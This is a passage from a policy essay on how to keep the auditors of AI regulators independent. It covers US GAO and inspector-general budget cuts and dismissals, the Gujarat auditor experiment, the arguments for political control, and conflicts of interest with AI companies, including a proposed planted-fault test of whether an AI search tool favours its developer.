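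The White House also doesn't change GAO's budget request before it goes to Congress, but Congress itself can threaten GAO's funding. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that GAO avoided a proposed 40 percent cut for 2026 and kept roughly the same budget. Almost 200 employees still left, and Brown told a House subcommittee that the information technology group had been hit especially hard. She warned that GAO might take longer to start new audits. GAO has asked for 5.9 percent more money for 2027, which would still pay for 4.2 percent fewer staff.

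The average inspector general's office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, cited in Newhouse (2026), *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. The federal workforce as a whole shrank by roughly a tenth during 2025, so general cuts explain some of this but probably not all.

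*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration also put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates the inspectors general. The council's shared website for their reports went offline for a time in October 2025. The inspectors general could still publish, but the public had more trouble finding their work.

A cut to an auditor's budget is harder to challenge than the auditor's dismissal, because every public body has to accept cuts sometimes. Legislators can compare the cut with those at the agencies the auditor checks. Even without a cut, if an AI regulator's budget doubled while its auditor's stayed the same, the auditor could check only about half as large a share of the regulator's work.

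### Choosing audits and publishing them

The UK Comptroller, who chooses his own audits, must consider the Public Accounts Committee's suggestions but can reject them.

GAO must audit what a congressional committee asks it to. It also accepts requests from a committee's senior minority member, such as the request that led to the chatbot tests, but only as a matter of policy. A new head of GAO could end that policy without a change in the law. Ending it would matter less for audits of the Trump administration after January, because Democrats will control Congress and its committees.

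The Defense Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing some intelligence matters, though Congress must be told. This power could extend to audits of how models are chosen for the White House's voluntary review, because the director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models qualify.

Pressure on what an auditor publishes is harder to document than a dismissal. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages at inspectors general's offices. The President replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. The law allows a president to do this if the replacement already works for an inspector general. The timing doesn't prove his motive, but other acting inspectors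 general could reasonably take the replacement as a warning.

GAO has kept publishing awkward findings under its acting head, including the reports on DOGE and on the Pentagon's AI plan. This is some evidence that the office's working culture can survive without a permanent head. But published reports don't show which audits GAO decided not to start. An audit office could reduce doubt on this point by publishing every request it declines, with a reason.

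### Follow-up

In 2025 budget director Vought told agency heads to treat GAO's reports and legal opinions as "non-binding", according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). GAO's recommendations are not legally binding, but agencies acted on most of them anyway, partly because Congress might ask questions. An instruction from the budget office makes it safer for agencies to ignore the recommendations.

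An audit can also fail because the legislature doesn't act on it. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee that approved Ueland, said waste and fraud had grown under Dodaro because Congress didn't act on GAO's recommendations. The majority party chairs every Senate committee, so when it also holds the White House, its chairs have little reason to pursue an audit that embarrasses the administration. Britain reduces this problem by having an opposition MP chair the Public Accounts Committee.

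### Who hires the auditor

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from another study in Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The auditors were private firms that inspected factories, so the experiment is evidence about who chooses and pays an auditor. It didn't test protecting auditors from removal.

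Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally picks and pays its own auditor. Over two years, researchers applied different rules to a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements ("back-checks"). In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

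Under the normal rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but back-checks put the figure at 59 percent, so auditors had wrongly passed at least 52 percent of plants. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by a modest average of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made larger cuts.

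The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the experiment how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney a week later, while two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

Even so, the result is a reason to worry about the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own external auditors, as New York City's employers do for bias audits. A legislature could instead let the regulator assign auditors at random from an approved list and charge developers for the audits. But few firms can audit a frontier developer, so the regulator might have only two or three to choose from, and some of those may have worked for the developer before.

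A public audit office could copy the back-checks by having a second team, or a foreign audit office, repeat a random sample of its own file reviews at the AI regulator. If the second team found 12 faults in files where the first had found four, the office would know that its clean findings deserved little trust.

### The case for political control

Elected governments are entitled to change AI policy. If voters choose a party that promises lighter regulation, an official who is protected from dismissal and obstructs that change frustrates their choice. Chief Justice John Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in the June ruling, writing that if the President can remove subordinates, they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). The three dissenting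 justices replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for more than a century.

The argument for political control is stronger for a regulator than for its auditor. A regulator makes decisions that bind companies, so voters have good reason to want some control over it. An auditor only reports what the regulator did, and voters need accurate reports to judge the government they elected. But auditors could misuse their influence by timing reports to damage a minister or by investigating only policies they dislike. The White House called the inspectors general it fired "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but the emails dismissing them gave no examples.

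Watchdogs can perform badly. Complaints against inspectors general go to a committee of their own council, and in 2026 GAO found that the committee's investigations routinely exceeded the 150-day legal limit. Some final reports didn't accurately reflect the investigators' conclusions, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE*, a release from Republican lawmakers. They are considering taking the job of handling these complaints away from the council. The council's chair, Cheryl Mason, is the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where she used to advise the secretary.

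Britain had a milder case. Sir John Bourn ran the National Audit Office for 20 years and retired in 2008 after press criticism of his spending on travel. Parliament later limited the job to a single ten-year term and gave the office a board with a majority of outside members. MPs also choose an outside firm to audit its accounts. These rules make the office accountable without giving ministers control over its findings. A rule that allows removal for misconduct, with published reasons, would probably do the same for inspectors general, but after the June ruling a US court might well strike it down.

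### Checking the regulator without judging the policy

Auditors usually respond to accusations of political interference by accepting the government's directive and checking only whether the regulator followed it. The inspector general for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this after the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop work in early 2025. According to National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*, the report described the office's role as "not to second-guess policy judgments" about staffing or levels of enforcement. It then set out the effects. Staff paused 463 examinations and monitoring events, and by June 2026 about 3,800 consumer complaints had waited more than 30 days for routing.

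The line between reviewing a programme and effectively repealing the law was less clear than the report suggested. The law requires the bureau to monitor and respond to complaints, and for three weeks in 2025 it did neither. Three weeks might be reasonable for a review, but two years would amount to repeal, and the statute doesn't say where the line falls. The inspector general prudently avoided the question because it was already before the courts, so the report doesn't answer it.

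Even the choice of which facts to report can imply a judgement on the policy. Suppose a minister tells the invented Model Safety Office to decide on every hospital model within ten days, while the law still requires an outside laboratory to repeat the pathogen test first. The auditor finds that the Office met the deadline for all eight models but cleared six before the laboratory had finished. The auditor's job is to report those six clearances, but if the report omits that hospitals got the models three weeks sooner, ministers will call it hostile, with some justification. The auditor should report both facts and leave parliament to decide whether the ten-day deadline is sensible.

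A government can also recast a failure as policy after a critical draft audit, with a minister announcing that the missed requirement was never a priority. The auditor should judge the regulator against instructions that existed in writing when it acted, and report the later announcement separately. Unwritten instructions are the hardest to audit. If an official drops an inquiry after a phone call from a minister's office, there may be no directive to audit against, and the auditor can only report that the file contains no lawful reason for dropping it.

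### Independence from AI companies

An audit office can be free of government control and still depend on the companies that the regulator oversees. INTOSAI's principles mostly concern independence from government, so an auditor of AI regulators needs separate rules on its ties to industry.

Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would leave an audit office with hardly any technical experts to hire. The usual alternative is to keep staff away from files about a former employer for a year or two. Suppose the office has six technical staff, two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google. Four of them could still work on a file about OpenAI. But a finding that the regulator is too lax in general would be unwelcome to all three companies, and keeping staff off particular files doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

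Shares are a more concrete problem, because former employees of AI companies may hold stock worth many years of a public salary, and they can't always sell it quickly if the company is private. An audit office should ask about holdings before it hires anyone. Recruits who can't sell shouldn't work on any finding that could affect the company's value, which would exclude them from most of the job.

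Secondments threaten an audit office's independence more than ordinary hiring does. An engineer whom a developer lends to the office for a year usually expects to go back, and the developer may still pay the engineer's salary. The Gujarat experiment suggests that being paid by the audited company can make an auditor's report too lenient. Offices can learn a great deal from developers' engineers by interviewing them as witnesses, without putting them on the audit team.

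Staff also leave for other jobs. British law restricts the jobs a former Comptroller can take, but developers will want to hire the technical staff who write the findings on AI more than the person who signs the report. A one-year ban on joining a developer would be fair if the office paid former staff for that year. Without the pay, the ban would mostly discourage good candidates.

AI tools can make auditors dependent on the companies that develop them, which is a newer kind of dependence. MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget* reports that GAO told senators in April it would use more AI in its own work. An office that uses a developer's model to search a regulator's files can test whether the model favors its developer by planting faults in some of the files. It might add 50 altered files about the developer and 50 about rival companies, with the same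 kinds of fault in each set. If the model found 45 of the rivals' faults and 38 of its developer's, the difference could still be luck, and the office should repeat the test with more files before drawing a conclusion. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid sending the files to a developer, but that model would have a developer too, and the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

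An auditor of the export ban that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June would need to be independent of both sides. The government could say that an auditor who found the ban unjustified was close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could say that one who found it justified was afraid of losing the job. The audit office couldn't prevent these accusations, but it could publish the team's past employers, shareholdings and software with the report, and let another audit office repeat the technical tests.
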